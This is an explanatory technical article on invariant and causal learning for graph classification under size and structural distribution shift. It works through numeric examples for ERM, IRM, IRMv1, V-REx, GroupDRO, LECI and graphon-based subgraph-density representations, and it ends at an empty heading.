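# Invariant and causal learning for graph classification under structural distribution shift

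## Why graph classifiers fail on graphs of a different size or structure

Graph classification assigns a label to a whole graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In the standard example, from chemistry, the graph is a molecule whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are edges, and the label records whether the molecule can stop HIV from replicating. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of eleven graph datasets, includes this task as GOOD-HIV. A classifier trains on molecules with known labels and then has to label molecules that were not in its training data.

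The usual classifier is a graph neural network (GNN). It gives every node a starting vector of numbers, which for an atom might encode the chemical element, and passes these vectors through a few layers. Each layer replaces a node's vector h(v) with a mixture of that vector and the vectors of the node's neighbours. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, analyse a version whose layer computes

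new h(v) = σ( W₂ h(v) + the sum of W₁ h(u) over all neighbours u of v + b ).

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b. The function σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After d layers, a node's vector depends on nodes up to d edges away. A readout step then adds all the node vectors into one vector for the graph, and a small ordinary network computes the label from it. None of these steps requires a fixed number of nodes, so the same weights can process a molecule of ten atoms or a protein with thousands of nodes.

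Training usually minimizes the loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, averaged over the pooled training examples. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It works well when the test graphs resemble the training graphs, but often works badly under a structural shift, a change between training and test data in graph size, connectivity or the substructures that occur. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the example of training on mostly tree-like graphs and testing on grid-like ones. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish structural shifts from feature-level shifts, in which the contents of the nodes change, and note that both can occur together.

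Performance can drop sharply. On GOOD-HIV, Gui and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so 50% is chance. ERM scored 83.7% on new molecules from the training size range and 59.9% on molecules outside it. Their synthetic dataset GOOD-Motif, derived from Spurious-Motif, joins a small motif (a "house", "cycle" or "crane") to a larger base (a wheel, tree, ladder, star or path). The motif alone determines the label, by the same rule in training and test graphs. Accuracy still fell from 92.6% to 68.7% on unfamiliar bases, and from 92.3% to 51.7% on unfamiliar sizes.

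### What changes when a graph grows

The task of counting edges shows how a GNN can fit small graphs perfectly and still fail on large ones. If every node starts with the same vector and the GNN has a single layer without the nonlinearity, the readout equals a·n + 2w·m, where n is the number of nodes, m is the number of edges, and a and w are learned in training. The right solution is a = 0 and w = ½, which returns m for every graph. But if all the training graphs have 10 nodes and 20 edges, a = 2 and w = 0 fits them just as well, as do infinitely many other pairs. With a = 2 and w = 0, the GNN returns 40 for a graph with 20 nodes and 80 edges. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer GNN, trained to count edges on data with too little variety, reaches a solution that does not generalize with probability 1 over its random starting weights. Penalizing large weights, the standard remedy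 for overfitting, does not in general lead to the right solution either.

Yehudai and colleagues' general result uses the *d-pattern* of a node, which describes the information a d-layer GNN can use about the node's surroundings. If all nodes start with the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, the number of its neighbours, and its 2-pattern adds the degrees of those neighbours. A d-layer GNN always gives nodes with the same d-pattern the same output. A slightly deeper GNN can produce any chosen output for each pattern independently, so the training data do not constrain its output on patterns missing from them. From this they derive a theorem about tasks that require predicting one number per graph. Suppose a d-layer GNN can solve such a task, and every large graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Then there is a GNN with at most d +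 3 layers that solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has arbitrarily large error on all the large ones.

New patterns arise easily as graphs grow. In a random graph where each pair of nodes has a fixed chance of an edge, doubling the number of nodes doubles the average degree. In a standard model of social networks, the best-connected node gains links as the network grows.

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but training might in principle avoid them. In experiments on synthetic graphs it mostly did not, and the trained networks did worse on large graphs the more the patterns in those graphs differed from those in small ones. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, conclude from this work that the failure reflects a shift in local structure rather than a lack of capacity in the network. *GraphUniverse*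 (2025) reports that GIN, a widely used GNN, learned to count triangles in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes but failed on larger ones, up to 700 nodes. On a task that labels single nodes from their neighbourhoods, the same change of size lowered most models' performance by only about 2%.

A change in graph size does not always do harm, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, attribute the disagreement to different application areas and different assumptions about what size changes. They compared graphs in five molecule and protein datasets by their spectra, the eigenvalues of a matrix that encodes the edges. The spectra of graphs of different sizes were about 2.6 to 3.1 times as far apart as those of graphs of similar size. Much of this gap arose because small graphs lack long cycles. Lengthening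 the cycles in small graphs to match those in large graphs narrowed the gap on all five datasets. Li and colleagues also found that d-patterns do not capture these cycle statistics well, so the pattern account, though proved, is probably incomplete for real molecules.

### Environments and two kinds of shift

A classifier can fail on unfamiliar structure, but also on familiar structure whose connection with the label has changed. For example, if most house motifs in the training data are attached to a star (a hub with spokes) and most cycle motifs to a path (a chain of nodes), a GNN can label most training graphs correctly by recognizing the star or the path, without using the motif.

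A second source of data in which the pairing is weaker could expose this shortcut. An *environment* is a group of examples collected under the same conditions, such as one range of graph sizes or one laboratory test. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue for keeping these groups separate. Shuffling a dataset, as is customary, makes the training and test data look alike, but it also removes the evidence about which relationships remain stable across sources.

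X is the input graph, or some feature of it, and Y is the label. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the rule P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, the test graphs put houses and cycles on wheels, which never occurred in training. Under *concept shift*, the relation between some feature of the input and the label changes. For example, stars now mostly carry cycles. Gui and colleagues note that a pure concept shift is hard to construct from such data, because re-pairing bases with labels also changes which whole graphs are common.

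The GOOD-HIV size split also has a concept-shift version, in which molecule size correlates with activity one way in training and another way in the test set. ERM scored 88.1% on data like the training data and 63.3% under the shift. Like the earlier figures, the 63.3% benefits from using shifted validation molecules to help choose among saved versions of the network. Choosing with ordinary validation data instead gave a score of 44.8%. This is below chance, as one would expect of a classifier that relied on size and was then tested on molecules for which size predicted the wrong label.

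### The causal assumption

To determine which part of a graph a classifier can rely on, researchers model how the graph was generated. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that specify which variables cause which others. An *intervention* replaces one of these equations, and the remaining equations determine what changes and what does not. Arjovsky and colleagues treat each environment as the result of an intervention on a shared model.

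*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to graph classification. Its model has two hidden variables, C and S, and an environment variable E that affects S but not C. C generates the *invariant subgraph* G_c, and S generates the rest of the graph, the *spurious subgraph* G_s. A further equation combines the two into the graph G that the classifier receives. The label depends only on C. S may still correlate with the label, since C or the label can influence S, but the environment can change that correlation. Therefore, only G_c has the same relation to the label in every environment.

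In the running example, the motif is G_c and the base is G_s. For a molecule, Chen and colleagues treat G_c as a functional group, a small cluster of atoms that gives the molecule some property whatever the rest of the molecule is. Graph size varies through G_s, since the same group can be attached to small remainders in one environment and large ones in another. Most methods based on this decomposition first select a subgraph, called the *rationale*, and then classify the graph from the rationale alone.

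The assumption that a small invariant subgraph determines a graph's label does not hold for every property. A molecule's total weight, for example, depends on the whole molecule.

### The worst-case objective

Write R^e(f) for the risk, or average loss, of classifier f in environment e. The shared aim of these methods is to choose the f that minimizes

max R^e(f), taken over all environments e,

where "all" includes environments that nobody has observed. Training data come from only a few of them.

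The objective is useful only if there is some limit on what counts as an environment. Otherwise, any environment with two labels could be paired with one in which every label is reversed. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in the first would be right 10% of the time in the second, and no classifier could do better than 50% in the worse of the two. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow any intervention that doesn't change how the label depends on its causes, and they also let the amount of noise in the label vary within bounds. For graphs, Chen and colleagues require all environments to share the generating process just described.

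Even with a restriction of this kind, the training environments may not show which relationships hold in unseen environments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) consider environments indexed by a number between 0 and 1, with data that change continuously along the index. They construct a case where a learner who knows every environment from 0 to ¼ still cannot tell which relationships hold in the rest. If the data instead depend analytically on the index, and inputs and labels take finitely many values, two different environments are almost always enough. A learner cannot tell from the observed environments' data which of these cases applies.

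### The two-piece graph model

The failure of ERM is easy to compute on toy data called *two-piece graphs*. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) define these graphs by the following steps.

1. Draw the label Y, either +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Pick the invariant piece that belongs to Y, except that with probability α pick the piece belonging to the opposite label.
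3. Pick the spurious piece in the same way, with probability β of a mismatch.
4. Join the two pieces at random into one graph.

Each environment is then a pair (α, β), where α is the same in all environments and β varies. The design follows a model by Kamath and colleagues that has two binary inputs instead of two subgraphs. That model abstracts an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues on images of coloured digits.

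In this example, the house and the star correspond to +1, and the cycle and the path to −1. The motif's value differs from the label in 25% of graphs in every environment. The base's value differs from the label in 10% of graphs in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two training environments gives a single environment with mismatch rates of (0.25, 0.15) for the motif and the base.

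| Accuracy of a classifier that follows | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the invariant piece (motif) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| the spurious piece (base) | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

ERM uses both the motif and the base, but in this example the motif never changes its prediction. Consider a house on a path. In the pooled data, the house gives odds of 3 to 1 for +1 (75 to 25), and the path gives odds of 17 to 3 for −1 (85 to 15). Combining them gives odds of 17 to 9 for −1, a probability of about 65%. When the motif and base indicate the same label, as with a house on a star, the odds for that label are 17 to 1. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore always predicts the label indicated by the base, and the motif only raises or lowers its confidence. This classifier is right 85% of the time in training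 and 10% of the time in the test environment.

The ERM predictor's confidence increases its loss. For these same rates, Kamath and colleagues compute a squared-error loss in the test environment of 0.985 for ERM, 0.375 for the predictor that uses only the invariant input, and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero, which favors neither label.

ERM has correctly minimised the training error here. The base is the better predictor whenever β is below 25%, so in a test environment with β = 15%, ERM would be ten percentage points more accurate than the invariant classifier. The invariant classifier guarantees an error of 25% whatever β is, while ERM's error rises with β towards 100%. Whether that guarantee is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much the correlations change between training and use.

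The base's accuracy drops from 90% in one environment to 80% in the other, while the motif's stays at 75%. Pooling the environments erases this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization to try to exploit it.

The failure also appears when a GNN has to find the pieces itself. Chen, Bian and colleagues generated two-piece graphs with three classes. When the invariant piece was more reliable in training (strength 0.8, against 0.6 for the spurious piece), ERM reached 77.3% accuracy on shifted test data. When the spurious piece was more reliable (0.9 against 0.7), accuracy was 42.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. For the second case, they give an "oracle" score of 78.4% as a reference for how well a classifier could do.

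These graphs are constructed to contain an invariant part, but real graphs may not have one. Navuluru and colleagues note that other researchers have challenged the causal assumptions behind the search for one. *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality* (2024) reports experiments in which the part of the graph that existing causal methods discarded as spurious predicted the label about as accurately as the part they kept. Each method should therefore be judged by whether isolating the supposedly invariant part of a graph improves on ERM under the shifts found in real data.

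## Invariant risk minimization when environments are known

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), as Arjovsky and colleagues define it, keeps the training environments separate, so it needs an environment label for every training graph, though not for test graphs.

IRM splits a classifier into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. In a GNN, Φ could be everything up to the readout and w the layers after it. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimize the total risk over the training environments, subject to the constraint that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately. For the usual losses, this means that the average label of graphs with the same features must be the same in every environment.

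In the running example, this constraint excludes the base. Suppose training uses the logistic loss, which is −log p when the classifier gives probability p to the correct label. The classifier outputs a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds it gives to the label +1. If a piece disagrees with the label at rate m, the best logit for a graph whose piece indicates +1 is log((1 − m)/m). The motif's rate is 25% in both environments, but the base's is 10% in one and 20% in the other, so no single logit is best for the base in both.

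| What Φ keeps | Best logit in environment 1 | Best logit in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a house (motif only) | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| a star (base only) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| a house on a star (both) | log 27 ≈ 3.30 | log 12 ≈ 2.48 |

A final classifier that assigns the house a logit of 1.10 is optimal in both environments. No single logit is optimal in both for the star, or for the house and star together. A representation that discards the whole graph also meets the constraint, because with balanced labels the best logit is 0 in both environments. But its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a representation that keeps only the motif, so minimizing the risk rules it out.

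### The IRMv1 penalty

The constraint is hard to impose on a neural network because checking one Φ requires finding the best w in every environment. Penalizing the distance between w and each environment's best classifier does not work well either. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which Φ multiplies the spurious variable by a number c, and the correct value of c is 0. As c approaches 0, the best classifier needs an ever larger coefficient to compensate, so the penalty is discontinuous at c = 0.

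Their practical version, IRMv1, measures instead how much a fixed classifier could still improve. Any rescaling of Φ can cancel a rescaling of w, so they set w to the number 1 and let Φ output the logit itself. Training then minimizes

the sum over environments e of R^e(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The derivative is zero in an environment if making all the logits slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss there. The penalty has weight λ.

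A classifier that uses only the base shows why the derivatives have to be squared. Its best logit on the pooled data is log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The derivative in each environment is this logit times 0.85 minus the base's accuracy there, which gives −0.087 in environment 1 and +0.087 in environment 2. Larger logits would lower the loss in environment 1, and smaller logits would lower it in environment 2. The two derivatives cancel in pooled training, but their squares do not. For a classifier that uses only the motif, with logit 1.10, both derivatives are zero.

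The penalty still has to outweigh the base classifier's lower loss. Averaged over the two environments, the base classifier has a loss of 0.42 and a squared derivative of 0.0075, while the motif classifier has a loss of 0.56 and no penalty. The motif classifier has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 19.

### Penalizing unequal risks

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues suggested as an alternative to IRM, uses a simpler criterion. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes it as a penalty on the variance of the risks. The objective is the average risk plus a weight γ times that variance.

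With error rates as the risks, the motif has risks of 0.25 and 0.25, so its total is 0.25 for any γ. The base has risks of 0.10 and 0.20, with an average of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. V-REx therefore prefers the motif only if

0.15 + 0.0025γ > 0.25, or γ > 40.

If the objective adds the risks instead of averaging them, the threshold is 80. Error rates change in jumps, so training uses a smooth loss instead. With the logistic loss, the variance of the base classifier's risks is again 0.0075, and the threshold is about 19, as for IRMv1. These thresholds come from comparing only two classifiers, while training searches over many, but they show that a small penalty can leave the shortcut in place.

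Equal risk also differs from invariance. If one environment contains more motifs that are ambiguous about the label, the invariant classifier makes more errors there, even though each motif has the same relation to the label in every environment. V-REx then penalizes the correct classifier for its unequal risk, but IRM does not.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the largest risk among the training environments. In the example, it selects the base, whose worst training error is 20%, over the motif, whose worst is 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, a solution to this kind of problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some reweighting of the environments. Reweighting does not change the choice here, because the base has an error between 10% and 20% in any mixture of the two training environments, which is always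 lower than the motif's. GroupDRO protects against new mixtures of known environments, but not against a test environment in which the base is wrong 90% of the time, because no mixture of the training environments produces that error.

### Training a GNN with these penalties

Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx requires a change to the GNN. Each training step takes graphs from several environments, passes them through the same network and averages the loss within each environment. V-REx adds the variance of these averages to the objective. IRMv1 multiplies all the network's outputs by a single dummy number w = 1, however many classes there are, differentiates each environment's average loss with respect to w, and adds the squared derivatives to the objective. Squaring a gradient from a small batch overestimates the penalty on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues suggest multiplying the gradients from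 two separate batches of the same environment instead.

GroupDRO uses the same average loss for each environment, but increases the influence of the environment with the highest loss. All three objectives can train either a GNN that takes whole graphs as input or one that first selects a rationale. A GNN trained on whole graphs ignores the spurious subgraph only if training produces weights that have this effect.

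Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on synthetic regression data, where it recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM. They then tested it on images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the digit and the colour mismatched the label at the same rates as the motif and the base. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only grayscale images.

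Kamath and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose those for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and a squared-error loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the version that best minimized the IRMv1 objective on the training environments did notably worse in the test environment than a predictor that always outputs zero. Someone without test data would have had no obvious way to find the better versions.

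### Too few environments, or test data too far away

For the two-piece example, which has only one spurious feature, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments are enough for the full IRM constraint to identify the invariant predictors. With more spurious features, two may not be enough.

Suppose two features of the base each predict the label, with strengths 2 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 2 in the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has strength 3 in both environments. If the noise is also the same in both, a classifier that uses the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. In a test environment where the strengths are −2 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label.

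Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which each environment has invariant features and d spurious features, all normally distributed around means that depend on the label, and the classifier receives a linear mixture of them. They prove that with more than d training environments, every useful linear solution to the IRM problem ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments and linearly independent spurious means, some solution uses spurious features, satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant classifier, so IRM selects the wrong solution even with unlimited data.

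Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee, also for linear models, requires a number of environments that grows with the dimension of the data. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but the spurious features in those experiments were simple. The base of a real molecule can vary in size, ring structure, chemical composition and much else, so a handful of size ranges might not be enough to separate the invariant part from every combination of these features.

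For nonlinear classifiers, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves like the best invariant one near the training data and like ERM everywhere else, where it can rely on spurious features. Almost all the training examples lie in the first region, so the classifier's IRMv1 penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, the classifier matches ERM on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time. The same argument applies to V-REx.

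This result proves that a classifier can have a near-zero penalty on the training environments and still fail on distant ones. Like Yehudai and colleagues' theorem about large graphs, it proves only that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. Size shifts often produce distant environments, since the test graphs can be larger than any in training. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs that the training environments cover. They hope that a simple rule, such as a linear one, will hold beyond that range.

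### When IRMv1 prefers a predictor that is not invariant

IRMv1 can also fail where the full IRM constraint would succeed. Its penalty only tests whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the loss. A classifier can pass this test even if the average label for a given output differs between environments.

Kamath and colleagues show this with a more reliable motif, which disagrees with the label in 10% of graphs in every environment. The base disagrees with the label in 20% of graphs in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. With a squared-error loss, they compute the best predictor under each objective, taking the IRMv1 penalty weight to infinity. The outputs below are for graphs whose motif indicates +1, and have the opposite sign for the other motif.

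| Objective | Output if the base agrees | Output if the base disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the base more than ERM does. When the motif and base both indicate +1, the average label is about 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so this predictor violates the full constraint. Its IRMv1 penalty is still zero in both environments because the errors on graphs whose base agrees with the motif cancel the errors on graphs whose base disagrees. Increasing λ from zero makes the predictor rely more on the base. Additional training environments do not help if the base's error rate stays below 28% in all of them.

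All three predictors follow the motif's sign, so each labels 90% of the test graphs correctly, and the failure harms only their confidence. With squared error, the failure occurs only when the motif is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time or more than 85.4%, so it does not occur in the original example, where the rate is 25%. When Kamath and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on coloured digits with the new rates, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM rather than worse. Khezeli, Blaas and Soboczenski (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, also note counterexamples in which the original IRM penalty is arbitrarily small for a representation that is not invariant.

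Sampling error can also make IRMv1 return a useless predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the motif's error rate was 25% and the base's was 10%, 20% and 30%. With these exact rates, IRMv1 with an infinite penalty weight found the invariant predictor. They then changed the rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. No useful predictor satisfied the constraint exactly after this change, and the solution always output zero. A finite penalty weight λ can tolerate such errors, but it has to be large enough to remove the shortcut and small enough to avoid this collapse. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

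The full constraint also has a weakness, because several predictors can satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two invariant predictors, one whose loss is always 0.47 and another whose loss ranges from just above 0.455 to nearly 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is at the low end of that range in every training environment, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

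### Using environment labels to select a subgraph

IRMv1 and V-REx compare losses across environments. LECI, short for label and environment causal independence, uses environment labels to decide which part of the graph to keep. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) introduces the method, which trains four components together:

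1. A selector divides each graph into a rationale and a remainder.
2. A classifier predicts the label from the rationale.
3. An environment adversary learns to predict the environment from the rationale.
4. A label adversary learns to predict the label from the remainder.

Training adjusts the selector so that the classifier succeeds and both adversaries fail. If this works, the rationale contains no information about the environment and the remainder contains none about the label. The environment adversary thus removes spurious parts from the rationale, while the label adversary keeps the selector from omitting part of the invariant subgraph.

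Suppose the bases are only stars and wheels in one training environment and only paths and ladders in the other, while house and cycle motifs are equally common in both. The environment can then be predicted from the base but not from the motif. If the bases are also unrelated to the label, selecting the motif defeats both adversaries.

In the two-piece example, the same criteria do not identify the motif. LECI's environment criterion detects parts whose frequency changes between environments, whereas IRM's detects parts whose relation to the label changes. Stars appear in half the graphs in both environments, and so do houses, so neither piece alone helps predict the environment. Only the combination does, because the two pieces indicate the same label in 70% of graphs in one environment and 65% in the other. The label adversary would even favour keeping the base, because a leftover motif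 predicts the label with only 75% accuracy, compared with 85% for a leftover base.

LECI's criterion can also reject the right subgraph. If one laboratory tests more molecules with the active functional group than another, the group helps predict the laboratory even though its effect is the same in both. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to methods that match the distribution of features across environments. The causal model in which the environment affects S but not C rules out such cases by assumption.

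LECI outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real datasets, and both adversaries contributed to the result. Part of its advantage may come from the environment labels, which many competing methods don't use. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) argues that these labels are expensive to produce and not always available.

### Random environments

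Many graph datasets have no environment labels, so several papers that propose graph methods split the training graphs into environments at random to include IRM in their comparisons. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that two random subsets of a dataset are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution.

In the two-piece example, a random split of the pooled data gives two environments in which the motif is wrong 25% of the time and the base 15%. The best logit for the base is 1.73 in both, so the base passes the IRM test, as the motif does. More generally, with unlimited data, the classifier that ERM finds on the pooled data is also the best one in each random subset, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. The V-REx variance is zero for every classifier, and GroupDRO minimizes the same risk as ERM. With limited data, the subsets differ by chance, and the penalties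 respond to that noise. A strong IRMv1 penalty may then do worse than ERM, as in the collapse that Kamath and colleagues found.

If a new graph method beats IRM under these conditions, it makes better use of unlabelled environments than IRM does of random ones, which can matter to someone who has no environment labels. But the test is close to a second comparison with ERM, and it provides no evidence about how the method would compare with IRM given real environments, such as size ranges or laboratories. A poor score for IRM here is also not evidence against the invariance principle.

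Splitting the data by one of its properties can create real differences between environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues caution that it may also destroy the invariance. Suppose we split the two-piece graphs by whether the motif agrees with the label. The motif is then always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while the base is wrong 15% of the time in both. IRM would therefore keep the base and discard the motif.

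## Size-invariant representations from a causal model of random graphs

IRM and LECI compare environments to learn which features are stable, so they cannot use training graphs that all have the same size. *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) replaces this comparison with an assumption about how graphs grow. If a certain kind of random process generates the graphs, some measurements have the same expected value at every size. A classifier that uses only these measurements can train on graphs of one size and still work on graphs of another.

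### Graphons and the causal model

The random process uses a *graphon*, a symmetric function W that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a probability. To generate a graph with N nodes, the process draws a hidden position U_v uniformly between 0 and 1 for each node v, then joins each pair of nodes u and v with probability W(U_u, U_v). The same W can generate graphs of any size.

If W always equals p, every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, and the result is an Erdős–Rényi random graph. If W equals 0.2 when both positions are on the same side of ½ and 0.3 otherwise, the result is a *stochastic block model* with two blocks of roughly equal size and more edges between the blocks than within them.

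Bevilacqua and colleagues' causal model generates a labelled graph as follows.

1. Draw a graphon W.
2. Set the label Y = h(W, Z_Y), where h is a fixed function and Z_Y is random noise.
3. Draw an environment E, which determines the number of nodes, N = η(E).
4. Give each node v a position U_v, and join nodes u and v if a uniform random number Z_uv is below W(U_u, U_v).
5. Give each node v an attribute X_v = g(E, W(U_v, U_v)), such as a colour.

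The inequality in step 4 has the opposite direction in the paper, which would make W the probability that two nodes have no edge. However, the paper's examples use W as the edge probability, and so does *Limits of dense graph sequences* (Lovász and Szegedy, 2004), which the model builds on. In step 5, the values W(x, x) do not affect any edge because no node has an edge to itself, so they can encode other information, such as the block to which a position belongs.

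A test graph comes from the same steps with the same W but a new environment E, which can change the graph's size and attributes but not its label. The test sizes may lie entirely outside the training range. The edge probability p of an Erdős–Rényi graph can be a label in this model, but the number of edges cannot, because it depends on N.

W has the same role as C in the model of Chen and colleagues, who treat the graphon model as a special case of theirs. In the graphon model, though, every edge gives a little information about W, and no particular subgraph G_c holds the information about the label. The invariant quantity is how often each pattern of edges occurs.

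As in the edge-counting task, an ordinary GNN trained on graphs of one size can learn a rule that fails on other sizes. For example, it can infer p from the number of edges, which works if every graph has 80 nodes but overestimates p on graphs with 140.

### Subgraph densities

To remove the effect of size, Bevilacqua and colleagues count small patterns and divide by the number of places where each could occur. Let F be a pattern with k nodes and G a graph with N nodes. The *induced subgraph density* of F in G is

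t(F, G) = ind(F, G) / [N(N − 1)···(N − k + 1)].

The denominator is the number of ways to assign the k nodes of F to different nodes of G. The numerator ind(F, G) is the number of these assignments that match F exactly, with an edge in G wherever F has one and no edge where F has none. The density is therefore the probability that a random assignment matches.

The house motif has five nodes and six edges. Nodes a, b, c and d form a square, and a roof node e is joined to a and b. There are 5·4 = 20 ordered choices of two distinct nodes and 5·4·3 = 60 ordered choices of three.

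| Pattern | Places where it occurs | Matching assignments | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge | 6 | 12 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| path of three nodes | 6 | 12 | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| triangle | 1 | 6 | 6/60 = 0.10 |

Each path matches in two orders, forwards and backwards, while the triangle matches in all six. The nodes a, b and e do not count as a path, because the edge that closes the triangle breaks the exact match.

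In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the expected densities of these patterns are p, p²(1 − p) and p³, whatever the number of nodes. With p = 0.5, a graph of 80 nodes contains about 10,300 triangles and a graph of 140 nodes about 55,900, but the expected triangle density is 0.125 in both. Lovász and Szegedy prove that expected densities are also independent of the number of nodes for any graphon. Their result is for densities that include copies with extra edges between the pattern's nodes. It also holds for induced densities, which are sums and differences of those densities.

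Training on graphs of one size can be enough because the invariance follows from the assumed model, and the classifier only has to learn from the training data which densities go with which label. The test densities fall in the same range as the training densities, so the classifier does not have to extrapolate. But if the assumed model is wrong, the method has no way to correct for it.

Bevilacqua and colleagues state as a proposition that if a representation takes the same value in the training and test environments, a classifier based on it has the same error in both. Representations of random graphs meet this condition only approximately, because the densities of any one graph vary around their expected values. The densities vary less in larger graphs, so a larger test graph can even be easier to classify.

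Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, observed this in a small experiment. They drew Erdős–Rényi graphs with p between 0.15 and 0.85 and trained a linear model to predict p³ from the densities of edges, three-node paths and triangles. All training graphs had 10 nodes. The error fell as the test graphs grew from 25 to 200 nodes. A second model had a separate weight for each of the 120 possible triangles among the 10 training nodes. They applied it to larger graphs by averaging its predictions over random sets of 10 nodes. Its error also fell as the test graphs grew, but was consistently higher than the first model's.

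### Three representations

Bevilacqua and colleagues turn the densities into a vector for the whole graph in three ways. In each case, a small ordinary neural network predicts the label from the vector.

The *one-hot* representation lists the density of each connected pattern of up to k nodes. Patterns with the same edges but different node attributes have separate entries.

The *GNN* representation replaces each entry with a learned vector:

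Γ(G) = the sum over patterns F of t(F, G) · GNN(F).

The GNN processes only the small patterns, in which a node has at most k − 1 neighbours however large G is. This avoids the unfamiliar d-patterns that Yehudai and colleagues describe. If the nodes have no attributes, the possible inputs to the GNN form a short fixed list.

The third representation uses a more expressive GNN, because an ordinary one maps some pairs of different patterns to the same vector. One such pair is a triangular prism and the graph that joins each of three nodes to each of three others. Both have six nodes with three neighbours each, so without attributes an ordinary GNN computes the same vector for every node. In the experiments, the ordinary GNN is GIN and the more expressive one is RPGIN, which adds identifiers to the nodes to distinguish them.

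A learned vector for each pattern also makes it possible to limit the influence of attributes. During training, Bevilacqua and colleagues take each pattern F, form a pattern H with the same edges but randomly chosen attributes, and add a penalty:

the average over patterns F of the expected distance ‖GNN(F) − GNN(H)‖.

The penalty pushes the GNN to give both patterns the same vector unless the difference between them helps enough in predicting the training labels. Deleting the attributes would remove useful differences as well as harmful ones.

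Counting patterns takes the most computation. Exact counting is practical for patterns of up to five nodes without attributes, and took at most a minute per graph. For larger patterns or patterns with attributes, Bevilacqua and colleagues estimated the densities by random sampling, which took up to about 20 minutes per graph. To reduce computation, they used only patterns with exactly k nodes in the experiments, where k is 4 or 5.

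### How large the graphs must be

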